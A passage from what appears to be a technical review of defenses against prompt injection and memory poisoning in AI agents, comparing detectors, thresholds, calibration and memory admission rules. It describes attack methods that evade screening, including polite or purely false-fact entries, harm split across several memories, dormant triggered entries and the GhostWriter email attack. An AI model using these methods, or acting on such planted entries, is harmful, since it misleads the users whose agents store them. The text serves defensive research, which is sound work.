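| ProtectAI DeBERTa v2 | 41.4% | 66.0% | 42.8% | 3.9% | 4.0% |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | 22.8% | 0% | 6.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Judge, GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 67.2% | 4.1% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
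| Judge, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.7% | 93.2% | 3.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Full Aegis, GPT-4o-mini | 67.7% | 74.4% | 3.5% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Full Aegis, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.1% | 83.2% | 3.5% | 0.1% | 0% |

The judges did best, even though both are small models that newer ones now outperform. ProtectAI's classifier found two thirds of the indirect injections but flagged about 4% of ordinary text, which is a lot for a memory that takes in thousands of mostly harmless entries.

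Haiku 4.5 alone detected more injections of both kinds than the full Aegis pipeline with Haiku 4.5 as its judge, and had the same false positive rate on NotInject. This is odd because Aegis flags an item if any stage flags it, so extra stages can only add detections. The judge inside the pipeline must flag fewer items than the judge alone, perhaps because of a different prompt or threshold, but Karunanidhi does not explain the gap. The pipeline costs less than running the judge alone, because it can skip the judge for many entries, and it also checks for secrets.

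The abstract makes Aegis look slightly better than the table does because it combines results from two versions of the pipeline. It reports 83.2% recall on indirect injection and a 1.5% false positive rate on NotInject, which are both decent results. Aegis reached that recall with the Haiku judge, which flagged 3.5% of NotInject, and the 1.5% rate without a judge, when it found 62% of the indirect injections.

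All of the attacks were also fixed in advance. Karunanidhi built a test in which the attacker adapts to the detector but did not finish it in time, and makes no claim about how well the screening would work against such an attacker.

### What each stage caught

Aegis records which stage flagged each item, so Karunanidhi could add the stages one at a time and see what each contributed.

| Stages switched on | Recall, direct injection | Recall, indirect injection | False positives, NotInject |
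|---|---|---|---|
| Format checks | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| + secrets detector | 0% | 62.0% | 0% |
| + injection rules | 14.4% | 62.0% | 1.5% |
| + judge (Haiku 4.5) | 74.1% | 83.2% | 3.5% |

Before the judge ran, Aegis had detected 155 of the 250 indirect injections, all of them through the secrets detector. Many InjecAgent attacks try to steal data, and the detected ones contained strings that looked like passwords or access keys. The rules written to find injections caught none of the indirect injections. They caught 14.4% of the direct ones, but the regex baseline caught the same percentage with the same false positive rate.

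Karunanidhi reports this openly and does not count the 155 as injection detection. The 62% reflects how many of InjecAgent's attacks happen to include something that looks like a credential. An attacker who wants the agent to remember a false payment policy does not need to include a credential. The invented email would also get past the secrets detector, because it asks for a password but does not contain one.

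The secrets detector also makes mistakes on ordinary conversation. When Karunanidhi loaded the chat histories from LongMemEval, a benchmark of long-term memory for assistants, Aegis rejected 109 of 124,462 entries (under 0.1%) as suspected leaks. These were conversations about configuring software that contained password-like strings, and none held the answer to a test question. The rate would probably be higher for a team of engineers, who discuss software configuration more often.

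### Trigger words in harmless text

ProtectAI's 42.8% on NotInject is a case of over-defense: the detector flags benign text because it contains words that are common in attacks. Li and Liu built NotInject in 2024 to measure this. They ranked words by frequency in a set of attacks and in a set of ordinary prompts, and picked out those that ranked much higher among the attacks:

Δr(w) = R_benign(w) − R_malicious(w)

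Here r is a word's frequency rank, with 1 for the most frequent, so a word with a large positive Δr is typical of attacks. A language model and three human reviewers removed unsuitable words, which left 113. GPT-4o-mini then used these trigger words to write harmless sentences, 113 with one trigger word, 113 with two and 113 with three, and people checked the results. In one of Li and Liu's examples of the problem, a user asks whether they can ignore a warning in their code. ProtectAI's detector put most of its weight on "ignore" and classified the question as an injection.

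Li and Liu tested detectors available at the time on NotInject and on separate sets of attacks. The false positives in the table are calculated from the accuracy they report on NotInject.

| Detector (2024) | False positives, NotInject | Recall on attacks | Time per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta Prompt Guard | 99.1% | 97.1% | 15 ms |
| Deepset | 94.7% | 91.5% | 15 ms |
| ProtectAI v2 | 43.4% | 48.6% | 16 ms |
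| GPT-4o as judge | 13.3% | 79.1% | 7,907 ms |
| InjecGuard | 12.7% | 77.4% | 15 ms |
| Lakera Guard | 12.4% | 53.2% | 710 ms |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.3% | 28.3% | 787 ms |

The two detectors with the highest recall reached it by flagging almost everything that looked suspicious, and Llama Guard 3 avoided false alarms largely by missing attacks. ProtectAI's false positive rate is close to the one Karunanidhi measured two years later, which suggests that NotInject gives repeatable results. Meta's detector changed a great deal between the two studies. The newer version, Prompt Guard 2, flags only 6.5% of NotInject, but it found less than a quarter of Karunanidhi's direct injections and none of the indirect ones. The two studies used different attacks, so their recall figures are not strictly comparable, but the newer model seems to raise fewer false alarms mainly because it flags less of everything.

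InjecGuard, Li and Liu's own detector, is evidence that a classifier can produce fewer false positives without losing recall. They first trained a classifier in the normal way, then fed it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token cannot be an attack, so any token it flagged revealed a bias. GPT-4o-mini wrote 1,000 harmless sentences around the flagged tokens, and Li and Liu retrained the classifier from scratch with these sentences added to the training data. False positives on NotInject fell from 35.7% to 12.7%, and recall rose from 76.0% to 77.4%. An established method for removing such biases reduced false positives to 13.3% but lowered recall by more than ten points.

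The detector's false-positive rate may be higher than 12.7% in practice. Li and Liu did not train on NotInject, but the same model generated the 1,000 training sentences and the test sentences, following much the same recipe of one to three trigger words per sentence. The detector might well flag harmless text more often when it is written by people who work in security or in a hospital.

### A guardrail with no false alarms

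Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, report a false positive rate of zero on NotInject. Their detector, LLaDA-Guard, is a masked diffusion model, which learns language by filling in words hidden anywhere in a text. A typical guard model reads the text and predicts one word, "safe" or "unsafe". LLaDA-Guard instead hides parts of the text and measures how well it can restore them, once on the assumption that the text is unsafe and once on the assumption that it is safe:

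s = log p(text | unsafe) − log p(text | safe)

If s is above zero, the unsafe assumption explains the text better and the detector flags it. Every hidden word counts toward the score, so one alarming word should not decide the verdict by itself. By default, the detector tries three patterns of hidden words under each assumption. This takes six reconstructions, while an ordinary guard model needs a single pass.

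The false positives on NotInject, by number of trigger words in the sentence, were as follows.

| Guard model | One | Two | Three | All 339 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ShieldGemma | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0% | 0% | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0% | 0% | 2.7% | 0.9% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0% | 0.9% | 3.5% | 1.5% |
| WildGuard | 0.9% | 0.9% | 2.7% | 1.5% |
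| Granite Guardian | 1.8% | 5.3% | 10.6% | 5.9% |

The models in the table are guards against harmful content, and Lek and colleagues tested how well they detect things like violence, hate speech and sexual material. An instruction to copy an outside address on client emails is none of these. The models' rates look far better than those of the injection detectors, but a detector that never flags anything would also score zero here, and Lek and colleagues don't report recall on prompt injection for any of the models.

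Li and Liu measured injection recall for only one model in the table, Llama Guard 3. It caught only 28.3% of their attacks, and its false positive rate was 0.3% in both studies. LLaDA-Guard works differently and might do better, but the paper doesn't show that it would.

LLaDA-Guard does raise false alarms on harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a mosquito. Lek and colleagues found that it flagged about 12% of PHTest, a set of such requests. WildGuard flagged 23% and the largest Qwen3Guard 20%, so 12% is good for a model with its detection rate, although Llama Guard 3 flagged only 5%. The most likely reason for LLaDA-Guard's zero false alarms on NotInject is that the words in that set trigger injection detectors but have little to do with the violence or hate that LLaDA-Guard is meant to detect.

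### Orders and polite requests

Detectors that react to alarming words in harmless text also tend to miss attacks that avoid such words. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) presents 16 attack scenarios for an assistant that manages email and calendars, with a commanding and a polite version of the malicious text. The commanding version uses an official tone to give the agent a rule, such as whom to copy on client emails. The polite version makes a courteous request or a false factual claim.

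Torres and colleagues ran the commanding and polite versions of the texts through two defenses against prompt injection. DataFilter, a Llama model trained for this purpose, detected none of the texts in either version. PromptArmor, which prompts a general model (here GPT-5.4-mini) to look for injections, detected 85% of the commanding texts and 6% of the polite ones. The researchers noticed that GPT-5.4-mini tended to label texts with authoritative language as injections. The polite texts still worked on agents without a defense, which stored nearly all of them and often acted on them later.

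The test is small, and Torres and colleagues give no false positive rates for either defense, so the 85% is hard to interpret. But the drop to 6% is too large to be an accident of sample size, and it affects how to read the benchmarks above. The 93% recall on InjecAgent applies to attacks worded like those in InjecAgent, and an attacker can use other wording.

In a sense, PromptArmor worked as intended. The attack message gives a new email address for a colleague, and the attack works because the agent accepts that address as correct. The message contains no instruction to the model, so a careful reader asked only to find injections might also let it through.

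### Statements that are merely false

Karunanidhi tested this weakness with entries whose only flaw is a wrong fact. For each of 120 LongMemEval questions, a language model received the question and the true answer, then wrote a plausible wrong answer and three short chat exchanges stating it in different contexts. The resulting 360 entries reuse the key words of the questions and otherwise read like normal conversation. They contain no instructions, requests for data or trick characters. Karunanidhi generated the entries in one pass and did not revise them to get past the filter.

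Aegis refused none of the 360 false entries, and the agent's accuracy on the corresponding questions then fell by about two thirds. All of the entries were labelled "untrusted", which is one of the conditions for calling the judge, so the rules for skipping the judge do not explain the result. The benchmark counts flags, and refusal is a stricter measure, but Karunanidhi says the false entries were not flagged either. The filter did refuse 109 genuine memories from LongMemEval because they resembled leaked passwords.

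Karunanidhi argues that a better filter of the same kind would not help, because nothing in the wording of a false statement shows that it is false. The entry listing 15 Spotify playlists for the user is false, but the same sentence might be true for another user. A score computed from the text alone must be the same in both cases, so more training or a larger model cannot make it reflect whether the sentence is true. The argument seems decisive for facts of this sort.

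A language model acting as judge is better placed to catch false public facts, because it has absorbed general knowledge. It could reject an entry that names the wrong capital of France without looking anything up. LongMemEval's questions are mostly about users' own lives and past conversations, where such knowledge doesn't help, so the 360 entries are close to the hardest case. Karunanidhi also asserts, without testing it, that no feature of style separates the false entries from the true ones. One model wrote all 360, so a classifier trained on its output might learn to recognize that model's style. Such a classifier would detect the model's writing rather than falsehood, and an attacker could evade it by rewriting the text by hand.

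The argument does not apply to a detector that can consult outside facts, and Karunanidhi accepts this by limiting the claim to "content-only" screening. But Karunanidhi goes too far in adding that a filter would need to know the answer to catch the false entry, and that an agent with such a filter would have no use for the memory. A company can check every incoming account number against a verified register of its suppliers' bank accounts, while the agent's memory holds thousands of other things that are not in any register. Louck's monitor already makes this kind of check before a payment.

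Neither Karunanidhi nor Torres and colleagues gave a detector access to an outside record, so how well such checks would work on incoming entries is an open question. Torres and colleagues came closest to testing this with their proposed defense, AM-Sentry, whose judge also considers who sent a message and whether it contradicts other memories. Its strictest version let only about 15% of the polite texts into memory with three of the four models tested. However, the judge also scores whether a text could change the agent's behavior, so the result does not show how much the outside information contributed.

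The main obstacle is finding a reliable record to consult. The staff schedule would show which day the clinic closes early, but a web search might not, since the attacker may have written the page it finds. The agent could check the number of playlists by querying Spotify if it had access to the account, but many facts about a person's life are recorded only in what they have told the assistant. For those facts, the agent can only compare a new entry with older ones. If they conflict, either something has changed or something is wrong, and the agent can't tell which from the conflict alone. People change jobs, addresses and playlists, and 78 of LongMemEval's 500 questions test whether a memory keeps up with such updates. A filter that refused every entry that contradicts an older one would block many false statements, but it would also block real updates, such as a user's new address.

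## Choosing the score at which content is blocked

The system treats an item as malicious and blocks it when the detector's score is above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless text. A recall figure therefore describes a detector at one threshold, and the same detector can have much higher or lower recall at another.

### Recall against false alarms

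In *PromptShield*, Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025) measured this trade-off for the first version of Meta's PromptGuard, which Meta has since replaced. They ran it at three thresholds on about 24,000 harmless requests and prompt injections.

| | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.999 | Threshold 0.99988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 2.91% | 1.80% | 1.03% |
| Recall | 22.82% | 17.02% | 12.81% |

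Cutting the false positive rate from about 3% to 1% also removed nearly half of the detections. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.999 removed only slightly more than a third of the false positives, because PromptGuard had scored the rest above 0.999. Meta had reported 71% recall at a 1% false positive rate on its own test data, so the choice of data made a larger difference than the threshold.

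The default threshold of 0.5 is right only if the scores are accurate probabilities and a missed attack does as much harm as a false alarm. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained one type of detector five times with different random seeds, and each time chose the threshold with the best F1, which combines recall and precision (the share of flagged items that are malicious). The thresholds ranged from 0.010 to 0.904, yet the five detectors performed almost identically on ordinary test data. For ProtectAI's detector, the threshold with the best F1 was 0.002.

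When most items are benign, accuracy, the share of all items that a detector classifies correctly, shows almost nothing about the tradeoff between missing malicious content and blocking benign content. Zizzo and colleagues tested OpenAI's moderation service on 10,327 benign prompts and 376 malicious ones. It caught only 7.4% of the malicious prompts but was 96.6% accurate, while a detector that never flagged anything would have been 96.5% accurate.

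Many papers instead report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen benign item. AUROC averages over every threshold, including those that produce too many false alarms to be usable. In Jacob and colleagues' tests, PromptGuard had a better AUROC than InjecGuard (0.874 against 0.765), but InjecGuard caught more attacks at a 1% false positive rate (20.4% against 12.8%).

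In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) found a more extreme case among jailbreak detectors that read a model's internal activations. One detector, MTK, had an AUROC of 0.942 on one family of attacks against Llama 2, but it caught only 11.4% of them at a false positive rate of 5.4%. Lowering the threshold slightly, to a false positive rate of 7.6%, would have caught them all, because most of the attacks had scores just below the original threshold.

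### Detection at a fixed low false positive rate

A builder can decide what false alarm rate is tolerable and find the threshold that produces it, instead of using the default. Jacob and colleagues compared detectors this way, including PromptShield, which they trained.

| Detector | Recall at 1% false positives | At 0.5% | At 0.1% | At 0.05% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptShield (Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters) | 94.8% | 87.8% | 65.3% | 47.5% |
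| InjecGuard | 20.4% | 16.3% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| PromptGuard | 12.8% | 12.4% | 9.4% | 1.5% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 2.0% | 1.3% | 0% | 0% |

PromptShield's lead is probably smaller in practice. Many of the test attacks followed the same templates as its training data, though with different wording. Jacob and colleagues also chose every detector's threshold on the test data, and they say they should have used a separate validation set.

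Newer detectors are not reliably better. *From Detection to Decision* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) tested four on 47,611 items. Jev is a commercial model that its developer trained to output usable probabilities.

| Detector | Recall at threshold 0.5 | False positives at threshold 0.5 | Recall at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 as judge | 82.9% | 13.0% | 8.4% |
| Jev | 35.1% | 4.8% | 12.5% |
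| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 6.8% | 10.0% | 1.2% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (22M) | 9.2% | 14.3% | 0.9% |

Prompt Guard 2 was no better than chance at this setting, since flagging 1% of items at random would catch about 1% of attacks. At a threshold of 0.5, it flagged a larger share of the harmless items than of the attacks. The judge looks useful at 0.5, but only if the builder can accept flagging one in eight harmless items.

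Nearly all the benign items in this test came from PIDS-Bench, which deliberately includes harmless text that resembles attacks, so a 1% false positive rate is a stricter limit here than on ordinary traffic. The choice of benign text also mattered for Shire and Kim's own DeBERTa detector. On test data similar to its training data, it caught 98.4% of injections at a 1% false positive rate. But at a threshold of 0.5, it flagged 31% of harmless prompts on security-related subjects from public collections. No threshold brought that figure below 10% while keeping F1 at 0.95 or higher.

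### How rare attacks change the meaning of an alarm

Suppose an agent makes 10,000 writes to memory, of which 10 are malicious. The true share will differ between systems. Karunanidhi measured the detection rates below for Aegis with the Haiku judge and for ProtectAI's classifier, using indirect injections for recall and ordinary requests for false positives.

| | Aegis | ProtectAI |
|---|---|---|
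| Recall | 0.832 | 0.660 |
| False positive rate | 0.001 | 0.039 |
| Malicious writes flagged | 10 × 0.832 ≈ 8 | 10 × 0.660 ≈ 7 |
| Benign writes flagged | 9,990 × 0.001 ≈ 10 | 9,990 × 0.039 ≈ 390 |
| Precision | 45% | Under 2% |

The two detectors differ by less than two detections and by about 380 false alarms. In general, with a malicious share s, recall r and false positive rate f,

precision = s × r / (s × r + (1 − s) × f)

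Precision depends heavily on the assumed share of writes that are malicious. With 100 malicious writes in 10,000, it would be 89% for Aegis and 15% for ProtectAI. With one in 10,000, it would be about 8% and 0.2%. Shire and Kim calculated a similar fall for their DeBERTa detector, from 89% when one item in ten is an attack to 7% when one in a thousand is.

The 0.1% false positive rate for Aegis is also uncertain. Karunanidhi measured it on 750 requests, so it must represent a single false alarm. The true rate could be as high as 0.7%, which would mean about 70 false alarms in the example and a precision of 11%.

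### Calibration

A detector is calibrated if its scores match how often items turn out to be malicious. Of the items that score 0.8, for instance, 80% should be attacks. Neural classifiers tend to be overconfident, as Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, point out, so their scores lie too close to 0 or 1. A common correction is temperature scaling:

p = σ(z / T)

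Here z is the classifier's raw output, σ is the function that turns it into a probability, and T is a number fitted on labeled data. With T = 2, a score of 0.9 becomes 0.75 and a score of 0.1 becomes 0.25. The correction makes the scores better estimates of probability, but it keeps the items in the same order, so the detector gets no better at telling attacks from harmless text. Shire and Kim roughly halved their DeBERTa detector's calibration error this way, but at a threshold of 0.5 the detector still flagged the same 38% of their full set of difficult benign prompts.

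Calibration also holds only for the mix of malicious and harmless items used to fit it. If half of that data was malicious, a calibrated score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 that an item is an attack. Where one item in 1,000 is malicious, the same score means odds of 9 to 999, or a probability of about 0.9%. A builder who blocks everything scoring 0.9 or higher would then block some items that are almost certainly harmless.

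Expected calibration error, the usual summary of calibration, can be low even when a detector's scores for attacks are badly wrong. It sorts items into bins by score, compares the average score in each bin with the share of attacks there, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to fuller bins. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) reports an error of 0.062 for a Prompt Guard 2 model on a test for harmful injections in documents, but an error of 0.907 on the attacks alone. The test had 60 attacks and 778 benign documents, so a detector that gave every document a score of zero would have had an overall error of only 60/838, or about 0.07.

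### Split-conformal thresholds

A builder can control the false positive rate without calibrated scores by using a method called split-conformal prediction. It needs a detector and a set of benign items, but no attacks. The version here follows *IDEA* (2026), which applies it to agents that operate graphical interfaces. With 99 benign items and a target of 5%, the steps are:

1. Score the 99 items and sort the scores from smallest to largest.
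2. Calculate the rank ⌈(n + 1) × (1 − α)⌉, where n is the number of scores, α is the target and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Here it is 100 × 0.95 = 95.
3. Use the 95th smallest score as the threshold, and flag any later item that scores strictly above it.

If a new benign item resembles the 99 others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The system flags it only if it ranks in the top five, which has a probability of 5%. Ties can lower this probability but not raise it. This guarantee holds for any detector, however badly its scores are scaled.

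The 5% is an average over possible calibration sets. If a particular set of 99 happens to contain unusually low scores, its threshold will flag too much for as long as it stays in use. For continuous scores, nine out of ten sets of this size will give a long-run false positive rate between about 2% and 9%. A larger set narrows this range. A 5% target needs at least 19 scores, because with fewer the required rank exceeds the number of scores and the system cannot flag anything. The minimum rises to 99 scores for a 1% target and 999 for 0.1%.

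*Brain-Prompt Injection* (2026) explains that the calibration items must stay out of the detector's training data because a detector may score familiar text differently from new text. The items also have to resemble future harmless traffic, which is much harder to achieve. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds for a 5% false positive rate using 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. On harmless prompts from real users, MTK's false positive rate was between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the model it protected. On a second collection of real conversations, the rate exceeded 5% in 19 of the 20 combinations of five detectors and four models.

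Resetting MTK's threshold on real users' prompts brought its false positive rate back to between 3.2% and 5.4%. But its average recall for Llama 2 fell from 96.5% to 57.0%, which means much of the earlier recall had depended on a threshold that flagged too many real users' prompts. The false positive rates in the base-rate example also come from Dolly, and the rates on real traffic could well be higher. A builder should calibrate on the agent's own recent writes, after checking that they are benign, because undetected attacks among them would raise the threshold.

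Some thresholds look similar but have no such guarantee. *SearchInject* (2026) describes a search-result filter whose threshold was chosen to give the highest recall while flagging at most 0.5% of clean results. The filter caught 80.4% of malicious pages in the calibration data, but the paper says the 0.5% limit may not hold on new samples. The calibration scores were also not independent, because the same page could appear several times under different queries.

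The guarantee applies to the unit the builder calibrated on. Some detectors split a long document into overlapping windows and flag the whole document if any window scores too high. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) gives the example of a 2,000-word document with 402 windows. If errors in different windows were independent, a detector with a 1% false positive rate per window would flag 1 − 0.99⁴⁰², or 98%, of harmless documents of that length. Calibrating on each document's highest window score avoids this problem.

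The method doesn't guarantee any level of recall, because it sets the threshold without using any attacks. *MemShield* (Deshmukh, Das and Kiran, 2026) reports that one judge's threshold rose to 1.0, so the judge met the false positive target by flagging nothing, and its recall fell to zero.

### What to do with a middling score

A system can do more than accept or reject an item. The table compares four responses to a score that suggests some risk.

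| Response | Cost if the item is benign | Cost if the item is malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Block: discard the item | The agent permanently loses the information, perhaps without anyone noticing | None from this item |
| Quarantine: keep the item where the agent cannot retrieve it | The agent lacks the information until someone or something releases it | None until release; full harm if the release check is wrong |
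| Human review: ask a person before storing | Delay and staff time | Full harm if the reviewer approves it |
| Lower rank: store it but make retrieval less likely | The agent may overlook it | It can still reach the prompt |

Lan and colleagues assign illustrative losses of 1 to a false alarm, 100 to a missed attack and 0.5 to a review. For an item with probability p of being malicious, the expected loss is 100p if it is allowed, 1 − p if it is blocked, and 0.5 if it is reviewed, assuming the reviewer is always right. Expected loss is lowest when the system allows items below 0.5%, sends those between 0.5% and 50% to review, and blocks the rest. The review band is wide because the loss from a missed attack is so much larger than the loss from a review. These cutoffs apply only to probabilities calibrated for the agent's real traffic; applying them to raw scores could produce badly wrong decisions.

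Reviewers also make mistakes, and Lan and colleagues tested the effect. Their system used a detector to screen items and sent the uncertain ones to the GPT-5.5 judge, which was set to miss as few attacks as possible. To miss no more than 1% of attacks, the system had to send about 92% of all items to the judge, so the detector saved very little work. At that setting, the system also blocked between 41% and 46% of benign items. The test set was deliberately varied and 88% of its items were attacks, so the review load would be different in a real system.

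None of these studies measured human reviewers. If the 10,000 writes in the base-rate example were one day's traffic and each review took two minutes, staff would spend about 13 hours reviewing ProtectAI's alarms and just over half an hour reviewing Aegis's. With ProtectAI, they would also see about 59 harmless items for every malicious one, and might start approving items without reading them closely.

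Review and quarantine only help if risky items get middling scores, and with trained classifiers they often don't. Biswas tested three detectors on several kinds of attack, and the attacks they missed had average scores of 0.01 or less. Benign prompts can also be wrongly flagged with high scores. In one run of Shire and Kim's DeBERTa detector on difficult benign prompts, 63% scored 0.1 or below, 32% scored 0.9 or above, and only 5% fell in between. Sending the middle band to a reviewer would have corrected few of these false alarms, and it would have caught almost none of the attacks missed in Biswas's tests.

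For detectors with more graded scores, quarantine seems the best default for memory entries that are not urgent, because mistakes can be reversed. The rule for releasing entries has to be strict and should not rely on agreement with other entries, which an attacker can fake. Quarantine works poorly for content the agent may need the same day, such as a user's new delivery address. Asking the user to confirm the address would take little effort.

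Lowering an entry's rank does the least damage to benign content, but how well it protects the agent depends on what else is in the store. In the clinic example, the false entry about Tuesday closing scored 0.96 for similarity, the true one 0.94 and the car park entry 0.60. If the agent retrieves two entries, a small penalty moves the false entry below the true one but leaves it in the prompt. The penalty would have to cut the false entry's score by more than a third, to below 0.60, before the car park entry replaced it.

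## Deciding what may be stored in memory

A detector's score measures how suspicious a text looks. An agent deciding whether to store the text should also consider who sent it, how useful it is likely to be, and whether it conflicts with existing memories. An admission rule combines several of these signals, usually into one score, and the agent stores the text if the result passes a threshold.

Dash and colleagues describe a vague system prompt instruction to save useful information, which agents often rely on when they have no such rule. A plausible false statement can satisfy this instruction.

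### A composite score for a clinical-records agent

Sunil and colleagues built an admission rule for an agent that answers questions about hospital patients by writing and running code. Each candidate entry contains a question, the knowledge the agent retrieved and the code it wrote. The defense works roughly as follows:

1. Search the question for suspicious phrases and control characters. If this is inconclusive, ask a language model whether the question is an injection attempt. Skip any high-risk question.
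2. Once the agent has answered, inspect its code for dangerous operations, such as opening network connections, and check whether the code is relevant to the question.
3. Compare the agent's answer with the correct answer in the dataset.
4. Optionally, run the code again in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do no damage.
5. Search the entry for known poisoning patterns, such as an order to replace one patient's identifier with another's.
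6. Combine the results into a trust score between 0 and 1, with a fixed penalty for each failed check. Store the entry only if the score is high enough and no critical check failed.

A deployed agent could not carry out the third step, because nobody has supplied the answer when a clinician asks a question. The experiments therefore relied on information that would not be available in a hospital. For future work, Sunil and colleagues suggest a more realistic check, in which the system would consult a database that nobody can alter whenever it met a claim that one patient's record has replaced another's.

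The defense was run twice against 101 poison queries, each designed to make the agent use one patient's data to answer questions about another.

| | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini-2.0-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate entries | 23 | 151 |
| Entries rejected | 23 | 69 |
| Scores of rejected entries | 0 to 0.40 (mean 0.28) | 0.28 to 0.40 (mean 0.35) |
| Entries accepted | 0 | 82 |
| Scores of accepted entries | None accepted | All 1.0 |
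| Poisoned entries among those accepted | 0 | 54 |

In the first run, the agent stored nothing in memory, which kept out poisoned entries but made the memory useless. Sunil and colleagues report that this stage blocked only two poison queries and that the rule also rejected benign entries. The earlier checks probably stopped most of the other attacks.

In the second run, two thirds of the entries the agent stored were poisoned. The paper does not report how many of the 69 rejected entries were poisoned, so readers cannot calculate the rule's recall or false positive rate. If each of the 101 poison queries had produced exactly one candidate entry, the rule would have rejected 47 of 101 poisoned entries (47%) and 22 of 50 benign ones (44%), which means it would have barely distinguished between the two.

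### A check that could not fail

Sunil and colleagues checked the scores in the second run by looking for accepted entries that scored below 0.5 and rejected entries that scored above 0.8. They found neither and concluded that the scores aligned cleanly with the decisions. But the rule bases its decisions on the scores, so the two would agree even if the scores were wrong. For example, a rule that gave every poisoned entry 1.0 and every benign entry 0 would pass the same check.

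The check can expose a bug in the code that applies the threshold. But to find detection errors, an assessor has to compare the scores with labels showing which entries were poisoned. Sunil and colleagues found the 54 poisoned entries only when they examined the content the agent had stored.

The poisoned and benign entries in memory had the same score, so a different threshold would not have helped. For the same reason, the defense's second filter, which acts at retrieval and lowers scores as entries age, removed none of them in a simulation with a threshold of 0.5.

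### Why the two runs differed

Sunil and colleagues attribute the second result to an overconfident model, which accepted the attacks' justifications for switching patients. This is plausible but incomplete, because a justification does not affect keyword matching, and all 54 poisoned entries contained a marker phrase on the input filter's keyword list. Yet a score of 1.0 implies that no check subtracted anything. Either some of the fixed checks did not run, or they ran without affecting the score. The comparison with correct answers, if it ran on these queries, should also have caught an answer based on the wrong patient's data.

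Comparing the two runs cannot settle the matter because one model served as both agent and guard in each run. Switching from GPT-4o-mini to Gemini changed which queries the agent could answer, what it wrote and how the guard judged the result. A model might also be a poor judge of an argument that has already persuaded it as the agent. To separate these effects, an assessor could test all four combinations of agent and guard, then switch off one check at a time. The plan for the first version of the defense included switching off parts of it, but the published results cover only the two full runs.

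The effect of changing models can easily be mistaken for the effect of a defense. *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) corrects an earlier version of the same study, which had tested a memory defense on one model and the undefended agent on another. The defense appeared to reduce accuracy by 4.4 points, but a new baseline showed that the change of model accounted for 2.9 of them. The remaining 1.5 could have been chance.

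### The same defenses on a wider benchmark

*MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) adapted both parts of the clinical defense and tested them on 1,227 poisoning cases with ten models. The defenses could see a candidate entry, its source and the existing memory, but not the correct answer or the later question, which makes the test closer to real use. The table gives the share of test questions on which the agent did what the attacker wanted.

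| Defense | All cases | One harmful entry | Harm split across entries | Entry dormant until a trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.6% | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% |
| Input moderation | 30.8% | 14.7% | 31.6% | 39.6% |
| Memory sanitization | 27.3% | 8.4% | 29.8% | 37.0% |
| Language-model judge | 17.8% | 12.1% | 22.4% | 19.2% |
| Consistency check | 20.1% | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% |

Both adapted defenses cut attack success by about half, far better than expected from the Gemini run. However, a single judge based on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, did better than either, so adding signals to a score does not necessarily improve it.

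All of these defenses did worst on attacks in which no single entry looks harmful when it is stored. In a split attack, the attacker plants several statements over time, such as that a company has a second server, that this server is faster, and that it has a certain address. Each might be an ordinary note, and the agent goes wrong only when it retrieves them together. A dormant entry describes what to do in a future situation, such as preparing a monthly report, and has no effect until then.

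This benchmark shows less clearly how much an agent loses when a defense blocks legitimate information. Where a defense had an adjustable threshold, Gao and colleagues set it to keep about 85% of clean entries. Accuracy without an attack still fell by less than two points for every defense in the table, presumably because few test questions depended on the rejected entries. In a separate test, they removed a necessary fact from the agent's memory and supplied it later as a legitimate update, so the agent depended on new information. A rule that rejected every update reduced attack success to 3.7%, but the agent answered only 2.2% of the questions correctly. The GPT-4o-mini run on clinical records, which stored nothing, would presumably produce similar results on this test.

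### True updates and false ones

The consistency check in the table shows how a weighted rule can confuse an attack with an update. It compares a new entry x with each trusted entry m already in memory:

r(x, m) = 0.45 × a + 0.35 × s + 0.20 × u

Here a is the overlap in wording between the two entries. The term s indicates a mismatch in a detail such as a web or email address, and u indicates words that announce a change, such as "update" or "replace". The rule caps r at 1, takes the highest value over all trusted entries and rejects the new entry if that value exceeds 0.58.

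Suppose memory contains a supplier's email address and a message arrives saying that the address has changed. If s and u are both 1, together they contribute 0.55, so an overlap of 7% is enough for rejection. The rule would reject almost any such message, true or false. Gao and colleagues report 93.7% accuracy for this check without an attack, but that figure does not show how the rule treats legitimate changes, because they wrote the clean background entries to memory without checking them.

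### GhostWriter

Torres and colleagues built an attack called GhostWriter around updates of this kind. An outsider or a business partner sends the user an email or calendar invite containing false information, and the user's agent stores it as part of its normal work. When the user later makes an ordinary request, such as emailing a colleague, the agent retrieves the entry and acts on it. The attacker never has access to the agent or its memory, but can adapt the message to requests the user is likely to make.

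They ran their 16 scenarios on five agents, each with four models. Every agent first built its memory from 32 emails and calendar events in a simulated working week. Without a defense, the agents stored about 98% of the malicious messages and acted on them about 60% of the time.

The memory's design made some difference. ExpeL, an agent that stores past sequences of actions as examples, acted on 28% to 63% of the attacks, depending on the model. Torres and colleagues suggest that agents are less inclined to treat an example as an authoritative fact.

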